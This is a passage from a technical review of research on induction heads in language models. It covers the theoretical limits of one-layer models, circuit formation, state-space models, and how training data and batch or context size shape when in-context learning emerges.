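in which the bold symbols are Alice's. Bob has put a question mark before the bit he wants and zeros before the others. The final question mark is the current token, so induction gives the symbol that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob needs.

At the last position, each head outputs a weighted average over the whole sequence. The weight on one of Alice's bits depends only on that bit, its position and the final question mark, so Alice can compute her part of the average without knowing what Bob wrote. For each head, she sends Bob her partial average, which is $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of her total weight. Bob adds his part and completes the calculation. The message takes $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$, and it must contain at least $k = (n-1)/2$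 bits, so $hmp \geq (n-1)/(2C)$.

This argument fails with two layers. After the first layer, the vector at each of Alice's positions can contain the symbol that Bob wrote before it, so she can no longer compute her part alone. The same transfer of information lets two layers perform induction. Two layers solve the task with a constant number of heads, constant width and a precision that grows only with $\log n$, provided the vocabulary is no larger than $n$. The gap between one layer and two is therefore exponential. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that similar arguments rule out small one-layer transformers for recognising correctly nested brackets.

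The theorem alone does not explain why real one-layer models lack induction heads. A model with 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers has $hmp \approx 147{,}000$, far more than the bound requires for a text of 512 tokens. The bound therefore does not rule out such a model solving the task by brute force, but training does not seem to find that solution. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), one-layer transformers were hard to train on a synthetic version of the task, while two-layer ones learned it.

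### Matching on more than one token

Predicting real text often requires a longer match. Earlier in a text, "Mrs" may have been followed by several names, but "said Mrs" by only one. Theorists study this with Markov chains of order $k$, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last $k$ tokens. If every text comes from a new random chain, the model has to estimate these probabilities from the text itself. A natural method is to find every earlier occurrence of the last $k$ tokens and count what came next. For $k = 1$ and the text "A B A C A B A", B has followed A twice and C has followed it once, so the estimate is two thirds for B and one third for C. An induction head that divides its attention equally among all the matches gives the same answer.

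For $k = 1$, *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each can implement an induction head, even without MLPs. The first layer needs only relative positions, and the second needs only token similarity. For higher orders, the best earlier constructions needed either $k$ heads or a third layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote et al., 2025) proves that two layers with one head each suffice for every $k$ if there is an MLP between them.

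Their construction is easiest to follow for $k = 2$. Let $e_n$ be a vector with a 1 in the place of the token at position $n$ and 0 elsewhere. The first head summarises the two tokens before each position, with more weight on the older one:

$$v_n = \tfrac{1}{4}\,e_{n-1} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,e_{n-2}$$

The second layer has to compare this with a summary of the two most recent tokens, which includes the current one:

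$$u_n = \tfrac{1}{4}\,e_{n} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,e_{n-1}$$

The vectors $u_T$ and $v_n$ are equal exactly when the two tokens before position $n$ match the last two tokens of the text, in the same order. The second head therefore attends most strongly to positions that follow an earlier copy of that pair. Previous constructions used an extra head or layer to compute $u_n$, but here the MLP computes it from $v_n$. The oldest token always has more than two thirds of the weight in $v_n$, so the MLP can isolate it with a threshold, then subtract it and add the current token.

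The first head in this construction resembles the head in Anthropic's two-layer model that attends to the last several tokens and feeds two of the induction heads. When Ekbote's team trained a two-layer model on chains of order 3, the first layer attended only to the last three tokens, with more weight on the more distant ones, as the construction predicts.

The theorem is about what weights could do, not what training finds. Its width of $6S+3$ for a vocabulary of $S$ tokens would be 393,219 for the vocabulary of Olsson's models. The team's proof that gradient descent reaches an induction head covers only chains of order 1 and a reduced model. They train this model in two stages, first the positional weights of the first layer and then the strength of the match in the second, with an MLP that already works.

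### Three layers and three possible circuits

With two layers and one head in each, an induction circuit can form in only one way, but with three layers, any two can supply the heads. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) examines which pair forms the circuit.

A model's weights can be described as a sum of elementary operations, such as "attend to the previous position" or "match the current token with what layer 1 wrote". Under simplifying assumptions, including fixed value matrices and no MLPs, weights that start as such a sum provably remain one throughout training. A two-layer model has 28 of these operations, and only four grow appreciably. Three of them form the induction circuit, in which layer 1 attends to the previous position, layer 2 matches the token, and the output layer reads the result. The fourth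 stores fixed pairs in the weights. A model with only the first three answered 75% of the in-context questions correctly. Removing any one of those three reduced this to at most 5%.

The three-layer model has these possible circuits:

| Circuit | Previous-token head | Induction head | Starting strength of its matching operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Random, 0 to 0.6 |
| 1–3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Always 0 |
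| 2–3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random, 0 to 0.6 |

The team trained several thousand of these models on short sequences of four token pairs followed by a query. The runs differed in the starting strengths of two matching operations, while everything else began at zero. After training, the team kept only one circuit at a time and counted the circuit with the lowest loss as the winner.

Only circuit 2–3 fits the simplest prediction, that a circuit wins when its own parts start out strong. It tends to win when its matching operation starts high. Circuit 1–3 seems to benefit when the matching operation of circuit 1–2 starts high, even though it does not use that operation. Circuit 1–2 seems to need both its own matching operation and that of circuit 2–3 to start high.

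Musat's team explain this by whether the circuits can share parts. Circuits 1–2 and 1–3 both use layer 1 as the previous-token head, so they help each other, while circuit 2–3 uses layers 2 and 3 in ways that conflict with the other two. A strong start for circuit 2–3 could therefore hold back circuit 1–3 and let circuit 1–2 form instead. Their map of outcomes fits this account, with sharp boundaries between circuit 2–3 and each of the others but a blurred one between circuits 1–2 and 1–3. The plots of 12 complete training runs also appear to support it, though the team did not test it by intervening.

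In this small setting, the initial weights largely determine which circuit wins, but predicting the winner from them requires knowing how the circuits interact. The experiment cannot show what circuit 1–3 would do with a head start of its own, because its matching operation always begins at zero. The setting also differs greatly from a language model, where all the weights start at small random values. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and several induction heads can form side by side.

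Trained circuits can also include parts that textbook versions lack. In a five-layer model that had to follow two links in a row (from A to B, then from B to C), the same team found four essential operations and three "aiding" ones. The paper's appendix shows accuracy falling from 92% to 59% without the aiding operations, although the main text calls the contribution of such operations marginal.

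### Recurrent and state-space models

The need for two layers comes from the way attention compares tokens, so it need not apply to models that work differently. A recurrent network reads the text in order and keeps a running state of fixed size. State-space models such as Mamba are recent members of this family, and in their basic form they update the state $Z$ and compute the output $Y$ from the input $X$ as follows:

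$$Z_i = A_i Z_{i-1} + B_i X_i, \qquad Y_i = C_i Z_i + D_i X_i$$

In Mamba, the matrices at step $i$ depend on the input at that step. The output at position $t$ weights an earlier input $j$ by $C_t A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1} B_j$. This weight depends on every token from $j$ to $t$, whereas an attention score in a first layer depends on two tokens. When the model reads "Dursley" after "Mrs", the update multiplies the part of the state that came from "Mrs" by a matrix that depends on "Dursley", so a single layer can combine information about the two tokens.

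Okpekpe and Orvieto found that one layer is enough in practice for a Mamba model, which reached 99% accuracy on the paired-token task. It solved sequences of 256 tokens with a width of only 64, while a one-layer attention model failed even at a width of 2,048. Removing Mamba's convolution, which might have acted as a previous-token head, lowered its accuracy only to 98%.

Mamba is much harder to train than two-layer attention models, which worked across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba succeeded only within a narrow range and scored near zero at most other rates. Some earlier reports that recurrent models cannot do the task may therefore reflect poor tuning. Their fixed-size state is still a limit, since Jelassi and colleagues showed in 2024 that the state must grow in proportion to the length of the text for the model to copy arbitrary strings.

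Okpekpe and Orvieto also tracked loss and accuracy during training, which few studies of these architectures do. The loss of the one-layer attention model dropped suddenly, much like the phase change, but its accuracy hardly moved. They suggest that training pushed the model toward induction heads that its architecture could not form. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to guess among the tokens in the context. With 16 pairs and a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, guessing among the 16 possible partners instead of the whole vocabulary lowers the loss from about 9.0 to 2.8 nats, but the guess is right only one time in 16. This agrees with their observation that one-layer attention models recall about one pair per sequence, however many pairs it contains.

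Their account of Mamba is inconsistent. The abstract describes its learning as unlike the formation of induction heads, while the section on training curves reports a bump similar to that of attention. Loss and accuracy are not enough to determine which description is right. That requires measuring what the layer attends to, such as with a prefix-matching score computed from the weights $C_t A_t \cdots B_j$ above.

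### Gather-and-aggregate heads

Research on larger models without standard attention has mostly studied them after training. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, with two Mamba-based models of similar size and with Zamba2-7B, a hybrid that has a few attention layers among its Mamba layers. They found that all four models retrieve information from the context in two steps. In a multiple-choice question, a "gather head" collects each answer option into the last token of its line. A later "aggregate head" then attends from the end of the prompt to these summaries and retrieves the relevant one.

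This mechanism resembles the induction circuit in that one head writes information about earlier tokens into a later position, where a head in a later layer looks for it. But a gather head summarises a whole phrase, and an aggregate head selects according to the meaning of the question. Bick's team did not test these heads on repeated random tokens, so we do not know whether any are also induction heads. They leave the mechanism's role in copying and in-context learning to further study.

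The mechanism depends on very few heads. The team cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first layers and kept a single head in each of the last two remaining layers. This model scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but only about 25%, or chance, when they removed either head. In the full model, on a task of looking up a word's number in a list of 20, removing the gather head lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%.

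The Mamba-based models spread their attention more smoothly and needed more heads to do the same work. In the hybrid, the attention layers took over the aggregating. Disabling nine of its attention heads reduced its MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9% but left its score on other knowledge tests at about 70%. In a Mamba model built by imitating Llama layer by layer, putting back one original attention layer raised the MMLU score from 33% to 50%.

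Researchers disagree about whether both kinds of model arrive at the same mechanism. According to Bick and colleagues, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that transformers retrieve by linking each key with its value, while state-space models retrieve directly. Bick's team attribute the disagreement to the difference in setting, since Arora's team trained models of up to three layers on synthetic tasks. One of the two Mamba-based models that Bick's team studied, Llamba-8B, was trained to imitate Llama and has its gather and aggregate heads in the same layers, so its agreement with Llama is unsurprising. The other, Falcon-Mamba-7B, was not trained this way, so it is better evidence that the mechanism arises independently.

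Neither Bick's nor Okpekpe's team tracked prefix-matching scores across the checkpoints of a Mamba-based or hybrid language model. Their results show that such models can learn to retrieve from context, but not whether they learn to do so in a short window, like the phase change in transformers.

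## Repetition in ordinary text and the time of formation

A model whose architecture allows induction heads will form them only if copying helps it predict its training text. Copying helps with ordinary text because names, technical terms and set phrases recur within a page, and a rare word that the tokenizer splits into pieces produces the same sequence of tokens each time it appears. Aoyama and colleagues examined how much repetition is enough and when in training the heads form. They ran three experiments, one on ordinary web text, one on artificial text with realistic word pairs, and one on fully synthetic text.

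### Start and steepness

Most of the models had two layers and 50 million parameters and were trained on one billion tokens. The team varied the batch size $B$, which is the number of sequences a model processes before each weight update, and the context size $C$, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. $B$ ranged from 4 to 512 with $C$ fixed at 1,024, and $C$ ranged from 4 to 2,048 with $B$ fixed at 16.

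In each run they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three straight lines to its curve: a flat start, a steep rise and a final plateau. The point where the first two lines meet marks the time of formation, and the slope of the second line measures how steep the rise is.

Larger batches made induction heads form at an earlier update but had no clear effect on the steepness of the rise. Larger contexts made them form earlier and also made the rise steeper. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. These models still had fairly high scores, because a head with only four tokens to attend to gives each a quarter of its attention by chance. The team therefore compared the scores with simulated random attention.

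To isolate the effect of repetition, the team kept both settings fixed and varied the share of text chunks with at least one repeated pair of tokens. They used chunks of 64 tokens because natural passages of 1,024 tokens almost always contain a repeated pair. More repetition made the rise steeper, with a rank correlation of 0.93. When only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. The rank correlation between repetition and the time of formation was −0.64, which the team treats as no effect because it is not statistically significant. However, the p-values are based on only seven models, and a sample that small could easily hide a moderate shift.

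Aoyama's team concludes that the number of tokens per update determines when the heads begin to form, and the rate of repetition determines how fast they develop. Context size affects both, because longer passages contain more repeated pairs.

### Predicting the moment of formation

The team then fitted a formula to 35 models. These were their own models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters and six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a public family with unusually early checkpoints. The number of updates $U$ before induction heads begin to form is approximately

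$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

The numerator is about 574,000. For $B = 16$ and $C = 1{,}024$, the denominator is $2.79 \times 73.5 \approx 205$, which gives about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16,384 tokens, so the heads begin to form after about 46 million tokens. For the Pythia models, which used $B = 1{,}024$ and $C = 2{,}048$, the denominator is about 1,470, which gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens.

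The Pythia settings therefore need about a seventh of the updates but 18 times the tokens. Multiplying the formula by the batch size $B$ and the context size $C$ gives the number of tokens, $N = e^{13.26} B^{0.63} C^{0.38}$. Doubling $B$ reduces the updates by 23% and increases the tokens by 55%, while doubling $C$ reduces the updates by 35% and increases the tokens by 30%.

Model size had no detectable effect (p = 0.97), which agrees with what Olsson and colleagues saw in their models. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy because both numbers contain the factor $B \times C$, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million. They would correlate strongly even if the predicted updates were poor. A stricter test is to fit the formula to 80% of the models and predict the updates for the rest. The formula then explains 77%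 to 93% of the variance, which is still good for a formula with only two inputs.

The constants also depend on how one defines formation. If it means a rise in accuracy on the repeated sequence, the exponents become 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context size, and the estimate for $B = 16$ and $C = 1{,}024$ rises from 2,800 updates to about 9,200.

The formula predicts too early a phase change for Olsson's small models, which processed about a million tokens per update in contexts of 8,192 tokens. It predicts a phase change at about 0.36 billion tokens, but the earliest in that study is at 1 billion. The slow learning-rate warm-up in Olsson's small models may explain the difference, since the formula does not include the learning rate and Aoyama's team completed their warm-up within the first 10 million tokens.

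### Frequency and reliability

The share of chunks with a repeated pair is a coarse measure, so the second experiment replaces it with two finer ones. Frequency is the proportion of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the proportion of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. Take the sequence

A B C D E F A B E F

Four of the ten tokens (the second A, B, E and F) are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the final F. Two of the four repeats are reliable, so the reliability is 0.5.

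The team generated sequences of 64 tokens from the word-pair statistics of web text. In the first half of each sequence no token occurred twice. In the second half the generator repeated tokens and pairs at chosen rates. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities, and fitted a curve to the models' final prefix-matching scores. The fitted score is one half where

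$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

Here $P_A$ is the frequency and $P_B$ is the reliability. Induction heads form above this boundary but not below it. The reliability has to be at least 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, but only 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9.

Reliability matters more than frequency in determining whether induction heads form. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair, and induction heads form. Swapping the two values leaves the number of repeated pairs unchanged, but no induction heads form. In the fitted curve, the score is more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency.

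A plausible reason is that frequency and reliability affect the loss differently. Suppose that B normally follows A with a probability of 5%. If the reliability is 0.9, a model that uses the earlier pair can raise this probability to 90%, which reduces the loss by about 2.4 nats each time A recurs. If the reliability is 0.1, it can raise the probability only to 10%, which reduces the loss by about 0.02 nats. The total reduction is proportional to frequency but grows much faster than linearly with reliability. Averaged over all tokens, it is about 0.24 nats when the frequency is 0.1 and the reliability is 0.9, but only 0.02 nats when the frequency is 0.9 and the reliability is 0.1.

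One cannot apply the boundary as a threshold to a real corpus. In 64-token passages of the web text from the first experiment, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. At that frequency, the boundary would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on this text with 64-token contexts did form induction heads. Repetition is probably less even in natural text than in the generated data. A surname may follow a first name almost every time, while "the" is rarely followed by the same word twice. The generator gave every token the same chance of repeating, and the team acknowledge that they do not know whether this is a sensible simulation of language.

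Corpora also differ in how repetitive they are. In The Pile, a mixed collection that includes code, 64-token passages have an average frequency of 0.34 and an average reliability of 0.35. A tokenizer with a small vocabulary also produces more repeated tokens because it splits more words into pieces.

### Word order, categories and common words

In the third experiment, the team built artificial languages of 10,000 tokens to test three further properties. A language has local dependency if the current token affects which token is likely to come next. It has categories if groups of tokens have similar successors, much as nouns do. The third property is the distribution of token frequencies, which could be uniform, bell-shaped, or Zipfian. In a Zipfian distribution, as in natural language, a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank.

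Induction heads formed only in languages with local dependency. They formed in all of these languages when the frequency and reliability of repetition were both 0.9, and in none when both were 0.1. Categories and the distribution of tokens mattered only near the boundary between forming and not forming. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only in the language with local dependency, categories and a Zipfian distribution, the one most like natural language.

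The finding about local dependency depends on the measure used. In some highly repetitive languages without local dependency, the models' heads had low prefix-matching scores but high copying scores, and the models completed repeated sequences well. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these heads may copy by another mechanism, but have not identified it.

### Formation time and final loss

Aoyama's team found that models that formed induction heads earlier ended up with a lower loss, but only up to a point. They compared models after a billion tokens of training and tested all of them on 64-token passages, so that models with longer contexts had no advantage. As the batch size grew from 4 to 64, the heads formed after fewer updates and the final loss fell. Beyond 64, the loss rose again, although the heads did not form any later. The loss followed a similar V-shaped curve when the team varied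 the context size.

The number of updates probably explains the rise. With a context of 1,024 tokens, a billion tokens allow about 244,000 updates at a batch size of 4 but only about 1,900 at a batch size of 512. Larger batches make the direction of each update more accurate, but this advantage levels off while the number of updates keeps falling. Early formation may therefore accompany efficient training without causing the lower loss.

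### Which texts form the heads

These experiments vary the repetitiveness of a whole corpus. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead look for the individual training samples that contribute most to an induction head. They retrained four Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters with frequent checkpoints and, in each model, selected one strong induction head. For every sample $z$ in the period when the head formed, they estimated the influence

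$$I(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample $z$, $f$ is the head's contribution to the correct logit on repeated random tokens, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The gradients are taken only with respect to the selected head's weights. Training on $z$ moves these weights against the gradient of $L(z)$, and the formula estimates whether this step makes the head copy better.

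The most influential samples are highly repetitive. They include XML files, LaTeX, computer code, database records and meaningless strings that repeat the same few letters hundreds of times. The top 10% of samples account for up to half of the total positive influence. Samples that help one induction head generally help the others too, but have much less effect on other kinds of heads.

To test these estimates, the team retrained the models with some samples masked, so that they no longer affected the weights, or duplicated. Masking the most influential samples, at most about 10% of the total, made induction heads form later or more weakly, while duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Masking or duplicating random samples had little effect. The selected samples also had a larger effect than a control set matched for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, so counting such repeats does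 not capture everything that makes a text useful for forming induction heads.

The masked models eventually reached scores similar to the others. The most repetitive texts therefore speed up formation but are not necessary for it. In a more extreme test, the team masked a random 95% of the samples during the formation period, and the induction score still rose.

The in-context learning score changed along with the heads. It fell when the team masked the influential samples and rose when they duplicated them. This supports a causal link between the heads and in-context learning, but removing repetitive text could also weaken other ways of using context, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such confounders remain possible.

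They also used a language model to extract patterns from the 2,000 most influential samples of the smallest model and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10–16% by the end of the period studied. Patterns from the 14-million-parameter model helped the 160-million-parameter model more than its own patterns did. In the smallest model, natural samples overtook synthetic ones once the team added 100,000 of them, probably because the synthetic text was too uniform.

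The timings in this study qualify the claim that model size does not affect when induction heads form. The formula predicts about 390 updates for every Pythia model, but in the smallest one the steep rise came between updates 1,200 and 2,000. The period Chen's team chose to study ended earlier for each larger model, and for the largest it ended at update 800. Aoyama's team included no model below 50 million parameters, so their result may not hold for very small ones.

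### Steady influence and a sudden change

Chen and colleagues divided training into intervals of 100 updates and found about the same number of influential samples in each, with similar scores, so the samples do not cluster when the heads appear. They then replaced the influential samples in updates 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in training. Samples from every period worked, and all of them worked better than random replacements.

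The team conclude that the training data push the model towards induction at a steady rate, and that the heads appear once enough of this push has accumulated. The sudden change therefore comes from how the model responds, not from an unusual batch of text. This account does not explain why the response has a threshold.

The published algorithm scores all samples with a single set of weights, so a sample's score depends on its content and not on when the model saw it. The even spread is therefore expected if repetitive texts occur at random throughout the corpus.

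*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measures influence at successive checkpoints and finds that it changes a great deal. In language models, the influence of tokens in induction patterns changes abruptly around known transitions. In a small network that learned to classify animals and plants, leaving out an example did the most damage during the stage when its estimated influence was highest. This is compatible with useful texts arriving at a steady rate, because the same text can have a much larger effect when the model is in the middle of a change.

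### Whether longer contexts speed or delay formation

Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts made induction heads form after fewer updates, but two studies of synthetic tasks found the opposite. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to recall a query token's partner from a list of pairs, as in Okpekpe and Orvieto's test. The training time to reach 5% accuracy grew with the number of pairs to the power of 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made this time almost five times as long. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified two-layer transformer on a similar task that the time grows with the square of the number of pairs.

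Aoyama's team attribute the difference to three effects of a longer context. The model gets more tokens to learn from in each update and sees more repeated pairs, both of which speed up formation. But the right token is also harder to find, because there are more distracting tokens and the match may be further away.

The synthetic tasks isolate the third effect. A language model learns from every token, but the model in these tasks learns from only one prediction per sequence, the query's partner, so a longer list adds no predictions. The partner is always in the list, however short the list is. The proof by Muşat and colleagues also assumes that every update averages over all possible data, so there is no noise for a larger sample to reduce.

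The first two effects should level off as contexts grow, while the third continues. Repeated runs by Aoyama's team with a batch size of 16 suggest that the benefit does shrink. They trained each configuration with three random seeds:

| Context size | Updates before formation, observed | Updates predicted by the formula | Tokens before formation, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
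| 256 | about 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 1,024 | about 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 2,048 | about 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |

Increasing the context length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates by about 11%, not the 35% that the formula predicts. At 2,048, the formula and the observation differ by more than 30 million tokens. The checkpoints there are 10 million tokens apart, so their spacing alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The last column also shows that longer contexts delay formation in ordinary text too when measured in tokens instead of updates.

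In another series, with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, induction heads may even have needed more updates to form with the longest contexts. Aoyama and colleagues consider harder retrieval a plausible cause, but they do not know whether it is the cause or whether the reversal would occur in other settings. If it does, their formula holds only for contexts below a certain length.

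The studies also seem to disagree about repetition, but they define emergence differently. Zucchet and colleagues found that repeating the query's pair within the list made the ability emerge up to four times sooner, whereas in ordinary text repetition mainly made the rise steeper. A steeper rise reaches a fixed accuracy sooner even if it begins at the same time. Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness, the tendency of the same item to occur several times within one context, shortens the effective length of the context because related items are closer together, but they leave this hypothesis to future work.

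## Whether a model learns from context or memorises

Repetition favours copying from context, but a pairing that recurs throughout training can also be stored in the weights. In ordinary text it is hard to tell which has happened, because most predictions draw on both. Much of the research therefore uses a small classification task that either strategy can solve alone. Chan, Santoro and colleagues at DeepMind designed this version of the task for *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). Their paper also introduced the idea that the statistics of the training data influence which strategy a model learns.

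### A task with two solutions

Each sequence has eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image whose label the model has to predict. The images are handwritten characters from Omniglot, which has 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters. Each character is a class and keeps the same numerical label throughout training. In a "bursty" sequence, the query's class appears three times among the eight pairs. A second class also appears three times, so the model cannot succeed by naming the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence the pairs are random, and with 1,600 classes the query's class is among them in only about one in 200 sequences.

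A model can solve a bursty sequence by finding an earlier image of the query's class and copying the label that followed it. This is induction, except that the match is between two images of one class instead of two identical tokens. The model can also ignore the context and recall the label from its weights. Both strategies give the same answer during training, so the training loss cannot distinguish them. Two kinds of test sequence can:

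| Sequence | Classes in the context | Labels | Query's class in the context? | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context test | Two new classes, four images each | 0 and 1, reassigned at random in every sequence | Yes | 1/2 |
| In-weights test | Eight different trained classes | Same as in training | No | about 1/1,600 |

In the first test, the weights hold no information about the two classes, so the model can only use the context. The researchers compare only its outputs for labels 0 and 1, so a model that repeats either label at random scores at chance. In the second test, the context doesn't help, so the model has to rely on labels stored in its weights.

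The tests measure which strategy a model tends to use as much as which it can use, since a model capable of both may apply the wrong one. Kapl and colleagues, who still used this task in 2026, also trained models on a variant that reassigns the labels in every training sequence. That variant leaves nothing to memorise, so it shows how well a model can learn from context.

### Burstiness, classes and labels

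Chan's team trained 12-layer transformers for 500,000 steps and changed the data one property at a time. When they raised the share of bursty sequences, the models did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights test. Copying a label solves every bursty sequence and almost no others, so the share of bursty sequences determines how often copying works.

They then kept 90% of the sequences bursty and increased the number of classes from 100 to 1,600. Again, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning declined. Each class now appeared a sixteenth as often, but this only partly explains the decline, because the model with 1,600 classes memorised much more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each class. Rotating and mirroring the characters gave 12,800 classes and shifted the results further in the same direction. This last result is harder to interpret, because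 some characters look the same after a rotation and so had several labels.

Having several labels per class independently favours in-context learning. The team gave each class a set of possible labels and picked one at random for each sequence. A model that relies on its weights can then only guess which label was picked, although the context contains the right one.

The team was surprised to find that in-context learning was weakest when all images of a class were identical, and that it tended to grow when they added pixel noise or used different drawings. Variation within a class makes both learning from context and memorising harder, because the model has to recognise a new image as a member of a known class, but it hindered memorising more.

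In all these runs every class was equally common, and no model did well on both tests. Large language models can both learn from context and memorise, so the team tried a Zipfian distribution, in which the class of rank $x$ has a probability proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With 12,800 classes and $\alpha = 0$, the models learned only from context. With a steep skew, they memorised the common classes and lost in-context learning. At $\alpha = 1$, they did well on the in-context test and also knew the labels of the ten most common classes.

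At $\alpha = 1$, those ten classes account for about 29% of the images. They recur often enough for the model to memorise them, but the other 12,790 are each so rare that no model memorised them at any value of $\alpha$. Copying from context therefore remained useful for most of the data. Musat and colleagues make a similar division in their theory, where common tokens have fixed partners and rare tokens have none. Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan's team call the match a coincidence and expect the best value to depend on the training set-up.

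The two strategies coexist less well than this suggests. The $\alpha = 1$ models could copy a label from the context when the in-context test counted only the two labels there, 0 and 1, but did not do so reliably when it counted all possible labels. They then often chose a label that was not in the context, so they did noticeably worse, though still better than chance.

Architecture also matters. Older recurrent networks of similar depth and size never beat chance on the in-context test, across 15 runs per design with different learning-rate settings. This result does not extend to every recurrent model, since Mamba succeeds at paired-token recall.

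### A race between two parts of the network

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, argue that the effect of many classes in their network comes from how fast the network learns, rather than from the more obvious cause, a lack of room to store the classes. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, had already reproduced Chan's effects in a minimal attention-only network. Nguyen and Reddy simplify the task further, using $K$ items, each a random vector with one of two labels, $+1$ or $-1$. A sequence contains $N = 100$ labelled items and then a target, which is always a copy of one of them.

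Each token combines an item with its label, so the network needs no previous-token head, and one attention layer followed by an MLP can solve the task by memorising or by using context. The study therefore covers the matching and copying half of induction, but not the formation of a two-layer circuit. The network memorised when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items and learned from context when there were far more. Near that threshold, training runs from different random starts mostly ended in one state or the other.

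To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy built a minimal model that adds the outputs of two independent parts:

$$P(\text{label} = +1) = \sigma\bigl(z_{\text{MLP}} + z_{\text{ATT}}\bigr), \qquad z_{\text{ATT}} = w \sum_{j=1}^{N} \operatorname{softmax}_j\bigl(\beta\, x_j \cdot x_{\text{target}}\bigr)\, \ell_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $x_j$ is an item in the context and $\ell_j$ is its label. The number $\beta$ controls how sharply attention focuses on the matching item, and $w$ controls how much the label found there counts. Copying works when both are large, but both start near zero. The MLP receives only the target item, so all it can do is memorise. Early in training, gradient descent changes the two numbers according to

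$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c' w\right)$$

The factor $c$ is the average probability that the MLP assigns to the wrong label, and $c'$ is a number between 0 and 1. At the start $c$ is one half, and it falls towards zero as the MLP memorises. The attention part then grows more and more slowly because little loss remains for it to remove. The attention part does not slow the MLP, because its own output stays negligible until copying forms. The model can therefore end up memorising instead of learning from context if the MLP finishes first.

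With $\beta_0$ for the starting value of $\beta$, copying forms at the time $t$ when

$$2\int_0^t c\, dt' = \sqrt{2\pi}\, N e^{-\beta_0}$$

If the supply of items is endless, $c$ stays at one half and the left side is simply $t$. The right side is thus the time that copying takes to form without competition. If $K$ is finite and the MLP can memorise everything, the left side levels off at a limit $I_K$, and copying forms only if $I_K$ exceeds the right side. Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs on their own to measure this limit and found that it grows as $K^{0.7}$, so ten times as many items raise it about fivefold. The threshold number of items then follows:

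$$K^* \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}$$

In the full transformer, the measured exponent was 1.41, so doubling the context length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. Comparing this with the predicted exponent is a demanding test, because the prediction comes from MLPs that were given no context. The formula also explains why some runs near the threshold learn from context and others memorise. A small difference in $\beta_0$ changes the formation time exponentially, and an induction head that narrowly fails to form in time never forms.

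MLPs trained alone memorised 10,000 items almost perfectly, so storage was not the limit in these experiments. Nguyen and Reddy leave open whether it matters in other networks. Their theory also covers Chan's Zipfian result. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, rare items dominate the loss and the MLP never finishes memorising them, so $c$ does not reach zero and copying eventually forms.

Whether the model learns from context or memorises also depends on chance imbalances in the labels. In a random context, one label is usually a little more common than the other, and the target is slightly more likely to have it. This pushes $w$ upwards before the model has learned to attend to the right item. When the researchers gave every context exactly 50 items of each label, this effect disappeared, many more runs failed to learn from context, and the threshold rose greatly. A threshold measured in one synthetic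 task is therefore a poor guide to the threshold in another task.

### Thresholds in other tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a threshold in a task that involves no copying. Each sequence lists up to 16 data points from a noisy linear function of eight variables, and the model predicts each value from the earlier points. The training set uses $M$ different functions. The best strategy for this set is to predict with an average of the $M$ functions, weighted by how well each fits the earlier points. A model that uses ridge regression, a standard method for fitting noisy data, does slightly worse on the training functions but can handle any new one.

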